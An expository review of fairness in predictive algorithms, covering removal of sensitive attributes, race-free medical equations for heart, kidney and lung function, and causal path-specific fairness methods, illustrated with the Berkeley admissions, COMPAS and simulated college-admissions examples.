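Public agencies often have to ration help. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, studied four programmes that can reach only a fixed number of cases. For each one they compared how often the model picked out members of different groups who really needed help. Models built only for accuracy had disparities of 30% to 100%. The researchers then removed the sensitive attribute, with different results in each setting:

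- In Johnson County, Kansas, a model chose people for mental health outreach to keep them out of jail. Removing race made it slightly less fair.
- In San José, California, a model chose apartment buildings for safety inspections. Removing median income changed neither fairness nor accuracy.
- In El Salvador, a model looked for pupils likely to leave school. Removing their age relative to their grade made it fairer but moderately less accurate.
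- On DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for American schools, a model looked for projects likely to miss their funding goal. Removing the poverty level made it somewhat fairer.

Neither of the two improvements eliminated the disparity. Proxies are one reason removal is unreliable. Lamba and colleagues add that a model given someone's group may learn patterns that make it more accurate for that group. They could not tell in advance whether removal would help.

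Setting a separate cutoff for each group worked much better, removing most or all of the disparity in all four settings with a negligible loss of accuracy. Lamba and colleagues think scarcity helps explain this. When far more people need help than a programme can reach, it can replace one high-risk person with another from a different group and still help someone who needs it. But the programme has to know each person's group to do this.

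Sometimes the attribute adds almost nothing to the predictions. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) predicted which students at a large American university would leave within a year, from the records of 93,457 residential students and 24,198 online ones. Including gender, minority status, financial need and whether a student was the first in the family to attend college did not improve overall accuracy and made the predictions only marginally fairer. The models already had each student's first-term grades, which are among the best predictors of whether students stay.

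### Heart and kidney equations without race

The American Heart Association introduced its PREVENT equations, which leave out race, in 2023 as an alternative to the pooled cohort equations. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* found that the new equations ranked patients about as well as the old ones and estimated their actual risk much more accurately in every racial group. This shows that an equation without race can beat one that includes it, but it doesn't show that removing race caused the improvement, because PREVENT also used newer data. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that the data came from 3.2 million adults between 1992 and 2022.

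Prediction errors still differ between groups. Au, Zhang and colleagues followed 542,848 Californians for up to ten years in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (2026). The basic equation predicted 16% too little cardiovascular disease for white adults and 18% too much for Asian adults. If doctors prescribed treatment at a fixed risk threshold, errors like these would lead to too few prescriptions for white patients and too many for Asian patients. The study did not include Black or Hispanic adults.

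Including race in estimates of kidney function seems to have harmed Black patients. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. American equations from 1999 onwards raised the result for Black patients, by 21% in an early version and 16% in a later one. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace this adjustment to an unsupported belief that Black people have more muscle. Patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted result of 18 would score 20.9 after a 16% increase, and would have to get sicker or start dialysis before the waiting time began.

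In 2021 a task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function. The national transplant network required a race-free equation from July 2022, and from January 2023 it told hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. A study led by Rohan Khazanchi compared transplant rates before and after the credits began. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates received a median credit of 1.7 years. Their transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly.

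These results measure the effect of the credits, not the accuracy of the new equation. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit. At the Chicago centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 Black patients under review regained waiting time, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Staff began with a list of patients who had identified themselves as Black, so the transplant system still needed records of race to repair the damage after it had removed race from the equation.

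The new equation has errors of its own. In a British study of diabetic kidney disease, *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* (2026), it underestimated kidney function by 7.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 7.5 in South Asian patients. The transplant threshold is 20 in the same units. Underestimates could lead to overtreatment, and overestimates could delay care. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that the same result now corresponds to different true kidney function in Black people and others. How much these errors matter again depends on how many people are near a threshold. Among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found lower estimates for people of African descent but little change in who counted as having kidney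 disease.

### The case for leaving race out

Race is a social category, and a difference between racial groups may result from harm that doctors ought to detect. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek et al., 2025) gives the example of the spirometer, which measures lung capacity. In the 19th century Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor, found that enslaved Black Americans had about 20% less capacity than free white Americans, and took this as evidence that they were suited to slavery. Later researchers also attributed such gaps to biology and overlooked malnutrition, poor housing and lack of medical care. A 1974 study of asbestos workers reported a 13% gap, and spirometers around the world came to include a correction based on it. A low reading then counted as normal for a Black patient, which made lung disease harder to diagnose.

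A stronger objection than inaccuracy is that an equation that includes race may set the wrong standard for healthy lungs, even if it predicts a Black patient's lung capacity better than one without it.

Even here, removing race has mixed effects. Two professional societies endorsed race-neutral lung equations in 2023, which give Black patients lower scores. A lower score helps people who need a diagnosis or compensation, but hurts people who must prove their lungs are healthy. Horsfall and colleagues cite estimates that the change would double Black adults' eligibility for disability payments and reduce white adults' by a quarter. But it would also disqualify more Black applicants from jobs that require a lung test, such as firefighting. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, switching to the new equations cut referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79%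 to 53%.

Racial labels are also crude. PREVENT overestimates risk by 18% for Asian adults overall, but Au and colleagues found that the overestimate ranged from 4% for Southeast Asian adults other than Vietnamese to 39% for Korean adults. Dividing every Asian patient's score by 1.18 would correct the average but leave estimates about 18% too high for Korean patients and about 12% too low for the Southeast Asian group. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* lists a similar concern about the old kidney equations, whose yes-or-no adjustment for Black patients handles people of mixed race poorly.

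A better variable can sometimes replace race. PREVENT has an optional version that adds blood sugar, a urine test and neighbourhood deprivation. In Au and colleagues' data, this version changed the 18% overestimate for Asian adults to a 4% underestimate, but increased the underestimate for white adults from 16% to 37%. Most patients had no result for the blood sugar or urine test, which may have affected these figures.

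For kidneys, the most promising substitute is cystatin C, a blood protein that doctors can measure alongside creatinine. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026) compared several equations with direct measurements of kidney function in English patients. Two race-free equations that used creatinine alone, including the American one from 2021, were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. The study found no evidence of such a difference for any equation that included cystatin C. Removing the racial adjustment from the older equations did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients.

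## How can an attribute be allowed to affect a decision by some routes and not others?

An attribute can affect a decision in several ways at once, and people may object to only some of them. A hospital that either includes race in a model or leaves it out treats all of race's effects alike. Researchers often illustrate these multiple effects with a dispute over graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

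### The Berkeley admissions case

In the autumn of 1973 Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that individual departments made the decisions, and each admitted men and women at roughly the same rate. The overall gap, which looked like discrimination, arose because women had applied more often to the most selective departments.

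A hypothetical university has two departments. Engineering admits 60% of its applicants and history admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to engineering and 20 to history, the university admits 48 + 4 = 52 men. If 20 of 100 women apply to engineering and 80 to history, it admits 12 + 16 = 28 women. Men's admission rate is 24 percentage points higher, although neither department treats men and women differently.

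A *causal diagram* represents this situation with arrows:

sex → department → admission

Each arrow means that the first thing directly affects the second. If the departments also favoured men over equally qualified women, the diagram would need another arrow directly from sex to admission. People can then judge the two routes separately. Most would condemn the direct route, and many would accept the route through department on the grounds that applicants choose where to apply.

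Not everyone accepts that sex can fairly affect admission through an applicant's choice of department. "Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley", the first analysis of the Berkeley figures, concluded that upbringing and education steered women towards fields that were more crowded, worse funded and less likely to lead to a good job. A diagram can show where a difference comes from, but someone still has to decide whether that source is fair.

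### Interventions and counterfactuals

Each variable in a causal diagram has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and from background factors, meaning all the influences the diagram leaves out. To predict the effect of an *intervention*, a researcher replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and recomputes everything downstream. For example, sending all 200 applicants to engineering would give men and women the same 60% admission rate.

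Intervening differs from observing. People who take a heart drug may have more heart attacks than people who don't, because heart disease both leads people to take the drug and causes heart attacks. Heart disease is then a *confounder*, a common cause of two things that makes one seem to affect the other. Intervening by assigning the drug by lottery would break the link between heart disease and taking the drug, and might show that the drug prevents heart attacks.

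A *counterfactual* concerns a particular person, such as a woman whom the history department rejected. To work out what would have happened if she had been a man, a researcher infers her background factors from what did happen, changes her sex in the equations, and recomputes her choice of department and the decision. *Counterfactual fairness* requires a model to make the same prediction about her in both cases. This forbids every route from sex to the prediction, including the one through department.

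Averages can hide what happens to individuals. Loftus and colleagues describe a rule that gives a favourable prediction only to people with attribute A = 1 in one half of the population, and only to people with A = 0 in the other half. If everyone had the same value of A, whichever it was, half would get a favourable prediction, yet changing any one person's value would reverse their result. If nobody has recorded which half each person belongs to, researchers cannot detect the rule from data, because no one is observed with both values of A. Counterfactuals therefore rest on assumptions that researchers cannot fully test. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that the usual assumptions are unlikely to hold for traits such as race and sex.

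### Separating the routes

Let A be the attribute, Y the outcome and M a *mediator*, a variable on a route from A to Y. Y(1) is the outcome if A is 1, and M(0) is the value M would have if A were 0. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome if A is 1 but M has the value it would have if A were 0. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, compare this to a nicotine patch, which gives a person a smoker's nicotine without a smoker's exposure to smoke.

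With E for the average over the population, the effects are

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

indirect effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

and they add up to the total effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. In the two-department university, let A be 1 for women. Women who applied to the same departments as men would have an admission rate of 52%, so the direct effect is 52 − 52 = 0 and the indirect effect is 28 − 52 = −24 points.

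Two groups can also differ for reasons the attribute does not cause. If one racial group happens to be younger, and young people commit more crimes, the groups will have different crime rates even if race affects neither age nor crime. Researchers call this a *spurious effect*, although the difference is real.

The calculation is easiest with linear equations. Suppose that

M = 2A

score = 3A + 0.5M.

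Changing A from 0 to 1 raises M from 0 to 2 and the score from 0 to 3 + 1 = 4. The direct effect is 3, which is the score when A is 1 in the score's equation and M stays at 0. The effect through M is 1, which is the score when A stays at 0 in the score's equation and M is 2. If only the route through M is acceptable, the remaining score is 0.5M. This is 0 for people with A = 0 and 1 for people with A = 1, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 4 to 1.

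Many cases have more than one mediator. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a construction firm where an applicant's sex could affect hiring directly, through their number of children, or through a test of physical strength. The firm may have good reason to use the strength test but no good reason to penalise women for having children. Having children might also affect the test result, which creates a route that passes through both mediators.

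A *path-specific effect* covers any chosen set of routes. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the calculation, which takes the variables in causal order. Each variable receives the attribute's new value along the chosen routes and its old value along all others. To see how this works, add a second mediator to the linear example:

L = A + M

score = 3A + 0.5M + L.

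Suppose the chosen route is A → L → score. M is not on this route, so it keeps its old value of 0. L is computed from the new value of A and the old value of M, so L = 1 + 0 = 1. The score is computed from the old values of A and M and the new value of L, so it is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The total effect is 7, of which 3 is direct, 1 goes through M alone, 1 through L alone and 2 through M and then L.

Some combinations of allowed and forbidden routes produce effects that cannot be estimated from data. For example, to allow A → M → score but forbid A → M → L → score, M must be 2 in the score's equation and 0 in L's equation. It is easy to put both values into the equations, but Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, explain that estimating the effect would require M to respond to both values of the attribute at once.

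### Proxies and legitimate explanations

Judging every route separately is tedious. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) suggests labelling a few variables instead. A *resolving variable* is one that the attribute influences in an acceptable way. Many people would count department choice at Berkeley as an example. A *proxy* is a variable that depends on the attribute and should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home.

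A sceptic presumes that every route from the attribute to the prediction is discriminatory unless it passes through a resolving variable. Someone with a more benevolent view presumes that every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. They can disagree about the same diagram because many routes pass through neither kind of variable.

Removing a proxy's influence may require giving the proxy to the model. Suppose an employer uses a written test, and applicants who speak another language at home score 4 points lower because of the language alone. Let X be the test score and P be 1 for these applicants and 0 for everyone else. The employer can cancel the influence with the rule

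corrected score = X + 4P.

An employer who deletes P cannot make this correction, so the 4-point penalty stays in the test score. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that withholding a proxy is enough if the proxy does not affect any other input.

The same problem arises with the attribute itself. Suppose a university accepts department choice as a legitimate explanation for differences in admission, and that reference letters reflect both an applicant's department and a bias that lowers women's scores by 3 points. If the university knows each applicant's sex, it can add the 3 points back. In later work, Kilbertus shows that without access to the attribute, a model of this kind can remove the bias only by ignoring the letters, which also discards the legitimate differences between departments.

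Statistics cannot replace the causal diagram in these judgements. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two diagrams, one with an unacceptable route and one without, can produce exactly the same data, so no test that uses only the data can always tell them apart.

### Putting the limits into a model

Nabi and Shpitser impose the limits during training. They choose the model that best fits the data among those whose forbidden effect lies within a narrow range around zero:

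maximise the fit to the data, subject to lower limit ≤ forbidden effect ≤ upper limit.

Nabi and Shpitser describe the result as a model of a "fair world" that resembles the real one as closely as possible. But the people it will be applied to come from the real world, and their records contain the effects of the forbidden routes. They therefore ignore some of the variables recorded for each person and average over the values those variables could take in the fair world.

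They tested this on records from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They assumed that prior convictions were a legitimate basis for prediction and forbade only the direct effect of race. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. The researchers required this number to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas removing race from the model lowered it to 64.0%. Controlled use therefore reduced accuracy less than deletion did, although this was one comparison on one dataset.

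Accuracy fell much more in a test on the incomes of 48,842 people. Nabi and Shpitser forbade the effect of sex on income, both directly and through marital status. Changing a woman's sex and marital status to what they would have been for a man multiplied her odds of a high income by 3.16. Bringing this combined effect close to 1 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Removing sex from the inputs left accuracy at 82% but, as Nabi and Shpitser point out, does not remove the forbidden effects.

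*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) objects that averaging wastes information, and instead corrects each person's record when the model makes a prediction. Suppose that M = 2A + u, where u is the part of a person's M that does not come from A, and that the route through M is forbidden. A woman with A = 1 and M = 3 must have u = 1. Nabi and Shpitser's method discards her M entirely, whereas Chiappa and Gillam's subtracts the 2 that comes from A and keeps the remaining 1.

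Real equations are rarely this simple, so Chiappa and Gillam trained neural networks to estimate the background factors. They altered a dataset of 4,526 Berkeley applicants so that admissions favoured men directly. A model that used both sex and department predicted these biased decisions with 71.6% accuracy, and one that used only the legitimate route through department reached 67.9%. Their method reached 67.1%, so it lost little legitimate information.

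On the income data, their method was 79.4% accurate at one stage of training, compared with 82.7% without the correction. With further training it fell to 74.0%, which they describe as the accuracy of a dummy classifier, one that makes no real use of a person's record. By that standard, Nabi and Shpitser's 72% was no better than a dummy classifier. The correction also depends on having the right equations. If the model misses part of the attribute's influence, that part ends up in u, and the method keeps it as if it were the person's own.

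Nabi and Benkeser ask which predictions are the most accurate once a forbidden effect has to be zero on average. If accuracy means small squared errors, they can write the answer as an adjustment to the ordinary prediction:

fair prediction = ordinary prediction − Θ × D / σ².

Θ is the size of the forbidden effect. D measures how much changing the prediction for this person would change that effect, and σ² is the average of D² over the population. The formula changes predictions the most where doing so reduces the effect the most.

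Suppose the ordinary prediction is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75 for people in group 1 and 0.5 + 0.2x for people in group 0, where x is some other characteristic, and the whole effect of the group is forbidden. One solution is to predict for everyone as if they were in group 0, which lowers every prediction in group 1 by 0.75. If the groups are equally common at every value of x, another solution is to give everyone the average of the two groups' predictions, which lowers predictions in group 1 by 0.375 and raises them in group 0 by the same amount. Both solutions remove the gap, but the second has half the average squared change.

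In Nabi and Benkeser's version of this example, group 1 is more common at high values of x and makes up 88% of people at the highest value. There, the formula lowers group 1's predictions by about 0.15 and raises group 0's by about 1.12. Together these changes exceed the original gap of 0.75, so group 0 ends up ahead at that value of x but stays behind in the middle of the range. The effect is zero on average, but two people who differ only in their group can still get different predictions.

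### The business necessity set

Forbidding some routes does not limit the strength of the permitted ones. In the earlier linear example, suppose only the route through M is permitted. Nabi and Shpitser note that forcing the direct effect to zero in such a model is the same as dropping A and refitting. If half the population has A = 1 and M has a variance of 1 within each group, the refitted model gives M a weight of 1.25 instead of 0.5, because M now partly stands in for A. Refitting thus removes the direct effect but increases the effect through M from 1 to 2.5.

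Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose a condition that rules this out. They call the permitted routes the *business necessity set*, after the legal defence. Their rule has two parts:

- If a route is outside the set, the attribute's effect on the prediction along that route must be zero.
- If a route is in the set, the effect on the prediction must equal the effect on the real outcome along the same route.

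In the linear example, the prediction is allowed to differ between the groups by exactly 1 because of M. The refitted model fails because its predictions differ by 2.5. A model that ignored M would also fail.

Plečko and Bareinboim use this rule to connect two standards of fairness that seem to conflict. With Y as the real outcome and Ŷ as the prediction, *statistical parity* requires the predictions to be distributed in the same way in both groups:

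P(Ŷ | A = 1) = P(Ŷ | A = 0).

*Predictive parity* requires a prediction to mean the same thing in both groups, so that people with equal predictions have equal chances of the outcome:

P(Y | A = 1, Ŷ) = P(Y | A = 0, Ŷ).

The disease in the earlier example affects 4% of one group and 8% of the other. Predicting each group's own rate satisfies predictive parity but not statistical parity, and predicting 6% for everyone does the reverse. Apart from a few degenerate cases, no prediction can meet both standards unless the outcome is unrelated to the attribute.

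If the business necessity set is empty, the direct, indirect and spurious effects must all be zero. These effects make up the gap between the groups' predictions, so there is no gap and the predictions satisfy statistical parity.

A full set leads to predictive parity, because the prediction must then reproduce every difference in the outcome, so knowing someone's group adds nothing to it. Matching the three effects is not quite enough to guarantee this, since a model could reproduce the differences between groups and still predict individual outcomes badly. But Plečko and Bareinboim prove that predictive parity holds for a model that learns the true probability of the outcome from the attribute and all the other variables. Sets that permit only some routes fall between statistical and predictive parity, so choosing between the two standards means deciding which causes of a difference are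 acceptable.

### Testing COMPAS

Plečko and Bareinboim applied their rule to COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. The attribute is race, white or non-white, and the outcome is whether a person reoffended within two years. Juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge are mediators. Age and sex are associated with race in the data but not caused by it, so they account for the spurious effect.

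The researchers imagined a court that permits only the spurious effect. Predictions could then differ between the groups because of age and sex, but not because of race itself or criminal records. They compared real reoffending with Northpointe's predictions and with new predictions adjusted to follow the ruling. The figures below show how many percentage points each route adds to the rate for non-white people relative to white people, with 95% confidence intervals.

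| Route | Real reoffending | Northpointe | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Indirect, through offences and charge | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

Northpointe's predictions violate the imagined ruling on both forbidden routes, but their spurious effect is statistically indistinguishable from the one in real reoffending. The adjusted predictions comply with the ruling on all three routes. The total gap across the routes is about 17 points in Northpointe's predictions, 8 in real reoffending and 2 in the adjusted predictions.

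"Direct" here means only that the effect does not pass through the variables in Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram. Nabi and Shpitser report that Northpointe's model does not use race as an input but does use facts such as family history and social status, which are missing from the diagram. The 6 points could come from proxies for race among these missing inputs, and some of those points might count as indirect in a fuller diagram.

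Plečko and Bareinboim then tried other rulings. Permitting no effects produced the predictions closest to statistical parity and furthest from predictive parity. Permitting both the indirect and spurious effects did the opposite and gave the most accurate predictions. Adding age and sex to the permitted set made little difference. Even the most permissive ruling they tested forbade the direct effect, but this probably reduced accuracy only slightly, because race had no detectable direct effect on real reoffending.

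### When a score becomes a decision

A prediction can satisfy the rule and still lead to a much larger gap when someone turns it into a yes-or-no decision. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a company whose managers used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. An accurate model whose only input is an applicant's sex gives every woman a score of 49% and every man 51%. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 50%, it hires every man and no woman, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

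The researchers separate the 2 points due to the managers' decisions from the 98 that the cutoff adds. They subtract each applicant's score from the final decision (1 for yes, 0 for no). The result is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for a man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for a woman, a difference of 0.98. They can trace this extra difference along the direct, indirect and spurious routes, just like the effect on the score.

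This leads them to divide business necessity into two kinds. Under both, the attribute's effect on the score along a permitted route must match its effect on the real outcome. Under *weak necessity*, the cutoff may not add any difference along that route. *Strong necessity* gives the company more freedom because it sets no limit on what the cutoff adds. Neither the score nor the cutoff may add any difference along a forbidden route.

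A cutoff can also shrink a difference. Suppose 50% of women and 70% of men applying for a job have a PhD, and the company's past decisions gave each applicant a 10% chance of being hired, plus 10 points for being a man and 50 points for having a PhD. The scores are 10% or 60% for women and 20% or 70% for men, so a cutoff of 50% hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else. The direct effect of sex falls from 10 points in the scores to zero in the decisions, while its effect through the PhD doubles from 10 points to 20.

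If the company may consider PhDs, strong necessity allows this doubling and weak necessity does not. The company would still fail on the direct route, because the definition allows no direct effect on the score, even if the cutoff cancels it in the decision. One reason to be this strict, even though only the decision affects anyone, is that a slightly different cutoff could bring the difference back. At a cutoff of 65%, for example, the company would hire men with a PhD and reject women with one.

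Plečko and Bareinboim also simulated a policy for intensive care patients at a Boston hospital that reserved the closest monitoring for the half most likely to die or to stay longer than ten days. Along the direct route, both the real outcome and the cutoff lowered Black patients' chances of selection compared with white patients. The indirect and spurious routes, which ran through factors such as diagnosis, age and chronic illness, raised those chances.

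They also analyzed COMPAS again under a different imagined court ruling, which permitted both the indirect and spurious effects. Race again had a direct effect on Northpointe's score that it did not have on actual reoffending. Detaining everyone with a predicted risk above 50% also increased the differences along the permitted routes. Whether this increase broke the ruling depended on whether the court meant weak or strong necessity, which it had not specified.

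## What do path-specific rules require, and what do they cost?

Every method for blocking some of the routes by which an attribute affects a decision starts from a causal diagram, and a mistake in the diagram can make the method fail. Suppose members of group 1 score on average 10 points lower than members of group 0 on a university's entrance test. Six of those points are due to coaching in exam technique, which fewer of them could afford, and four are due to schools that taught them less of the subject. The university wants to block the route through coaching and allow the route through knowledge, so it should add 6 points to group 1's scores.

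If the university's diagram has no arrow from group to coaching, the university will attribute the whole gap to knowledge and add no points, so the forbidden route will keep its full effect. If the diagram has no arrow from group to knowledge, the university will add 10 points and block the legitimate route too. If the university has only each applicant's group and score, the correct diagram and both wrong ones fit the data equally well.

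### Too many diagrams

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ diagrams. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to search for plausible ones. They resample the data many times, collect every diagram the algorithm finds, and repeat the same fairness test with each. The spread of the results shows how much the test result depends on the diagram.

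The researchers tried this on invented data about 1,000 people, each with a group and two other features. They trained a model on the two features alone and estimated what share of its negative predictions would turn positive if a person's group changed from 0 to 1. For one type of model, the share was 59.5% when they specified only that group came causally before the features. It fell to 0.3%, with the same data, when they ruled out a direct effect of group on one of the features. With no restrictions, the average was 21%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 68%.

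Some verdicts depend less on the choice of causal diagram. On the COMPAS records of defendants in Florida, Valério and colleagues specified that race, age and sex came before criminal history and did not affect one another. For the same type of model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black turned 28.8% of predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, and this figure hardly varied between diagrams. But the procedure assumes that the data include every relevant variable, so the figure could still be wrong if one is missing.

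### Hidden common causes

Most causal fairness methods assume that the background factors behind different variables are independent, and that nothing affects both the sensitive attribute and another variable. Fawkes and colleagues point out that this treats the attribute as if it were assigned at random. It implies that if the men who applied to a law school had been born female, their average grades would have been the same as those of the women who applied.

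That might be roughly true of sex in a whole population, but applicants are not a random sample of the population. Suppose 100 men and 100 women could apply to law school, and half of each group is talented. If all the men apply but discouragement keeps the untalented women from applying, then all the female applicants are talented and only half the male ones are. In a causal model fitted to the applicants, being female would appear to raise talent. A rule that blocked this apparent path from sex to talent would then mark women down.

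Fawkes and colleagues give a similar example about disability. Someone who can study only half as long as others and still does well enough to apply is probably exceptional. But under the usual calculation, this person would have been an average applicant without the disability.

Researchers can sometimes detect the problem from the data. Women were about 0.48 times as likely as men to appear in the income dataset that Nabi and Shpitser, and Chiappa and Gillam, used to test their methods. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, if the usual assumption held, no set of women with the same recorded features could have more than a 48% chance of appearing in it. But the dataset's rules required including every woman in the census who met its thresholds for hours and earnings. The assumption therefore fails, so it can't guarantee that researchers can estimate the path-specific effects in those experiments.

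Weaker tests can work despite some hidden causes. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) allows for confounding and derives inequalities that admissions data must satisfy if sex has no forbidden effect on the decision. Within the class of models it considers, a violation would be evidence of unfairness. If the data satisfy the inequalities, a fair explanation is possible but not proven.

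### Changing someone's race

A counterfactual about race also has to define what it means to change race. A researcher might define it as showing an employer a different name on an otherwise identical application. This is easy to carry out, and *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* suggests that studying perceived race can sometimes avoid the difficulty of defining the change. But changing the name at the moment of application cannot alter the applicant's earlier schooling or grades, so it cannot be used to measure effects along causal paths that run through them.

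The alternative is to imagine that the person had been of another race since birth, but it is unclear what else should then change. In the United States, race is correlated with family education, wealth and neighbourhood. Fawkes and colleagues describe two views of race. If it is a social category bound up with a history of unequal resources, the imagined person should perhaps grow up with different resources, but it is then hard to separate race from its consequences. If race is separate from those circumstances, it is correlated with things it did not cause, which violates the lottery assumption. Adding the parents' race to the diagram raises the same problem for the parents.

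Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, doubt that anyone can make such counterfactuals precise. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for a narrow question about names on applications, but fair for many diagrams in which race affects everything from schooling to test scores.

### What the rules cost in college admissions

A causal rule may produce decisions that nobody likes, even when the causal diagram is perfect. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues) divides causal definitions of fairness into two families. The first limits how decisions affect disparities. For example, it might require a college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and to do the same among those who would not. The second limits how an attribute such as race affects decisions,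 and includes counterfactual fairness and path-specific rules.

The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants, about a third of them from a disadvantaged group. The college can admit half of the applicants and sees only their race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities E, which affect both academic preparation M and the test score T:

E = 1 + chance, or 0 + chance for the disadvantaged group

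M = E + chance

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M + chance.

An applicant's chance of graduating from any college is 1 / (1 + e^(−(M − 0.5 + 0.5D))), where M is the applicant's preparation and D is 1 if the college admits them and 0 if it doesn't. For an admitted applicant, the chance is 73% at the advantaged group's average preparation (M = 1) and 50% at the disadvantaged group's average (M = 0).

Each stakeholder values an admission at

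chance of graduating if admitted + λ for a disadvantaged applicant,

where λ is zero or more and measures how much that person cares about diversity. At λ = 0.25, a disadvantaged applicant with a 50% chance of graduating is worth as much as an advantaged one with a 75% chance.

For each fairness definition, Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best policy that satisfied it at λ = 0.25. In every case, another policy both admitted more disadvantaged students and produced more graduates. The efficient policies used a separate cutoff for each group.

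The researchers then proved a general version. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if there is a feasible alternative that every stakeholder prefers. For almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies a path-specific rule, counterfactual fairness, or either of two definitions from the first family is strongly Pareto dominated. The theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, though they may disagree about how much diversity matters. It also assumes that the value of applicants varies smoothly, without large clusters at a single value.

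This is because an efficient policy has only one cutoff per group to adjust, while these definitions usually impose more conditions than there are cutoffs. A particular population might happen to satisfy them all, but almost any small change to it would end that. A third definition from the first family, *counterfactual predictive parity*, is less demanding. It requires only that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted be the same in every group. An efficient policy can sometimes satisfy this, though not in the admissions example.

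The theorem shows that a better policy exists in almost every case, but it doesn't show how much better that policy is. The loss could therefore be too small to matter.

### When the rule becomes a lottery

In the admissions model, path-specific fairness causes a large loss. The forbidden route runs from race through opportunities directly to the test score, and might represent access to test preparation. The rule requires that, among applicants with the same race and score, the proportion admitted would stay the same if race changed along that route. The only policies that satisfy this give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their score or race. Counterfactual fairness has the same result. Since the college can admit half its applicants, the best it can do is toss a coin for each one.

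To see why, take the applicants with the highest chance of admission, say 80%. If their race were changed, some would score 55, some 60 and others 70. The rule requires their average chance of admission across these new scores to be 80%. Since no chance is higher than 80%, every one of these scores must also give an 80% chance. If the change could produce every score in the other group, everyone in that group must have an 80% chance. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group must have an 80% chance too.

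The result depends on that uncertainty about the new scores. If changing race shifted every score by exactly 5 points, the college could satisfy the rule with two cutoffs 5 points apart. The linear examples in the previous section worked neatly because they contained fixed shifts like this. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such shifts are rare in reality.

The result also depends on comparing applicants who are alike in everything the college observes. Nabi and Shpitser's version controls an average effect across a wider population, so it does not necessarily lead to a lottery, though the theorem about dominated policies usually still applies. A different odd result can occur when the college records a fact that race does not affect. For example, if it also recorded age, and age were unrelated to race, the rule would let it select students by age but not by test score.

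### Fairness as a constraint

A defender of path-specific rules can reply that the theorem's standard is the wrong one for judging them. The theorem covers stakeholders who care about graduates and diversity, but not people who think it wrong to reject an applicant because of a biased test, whatever the effect on the student body.

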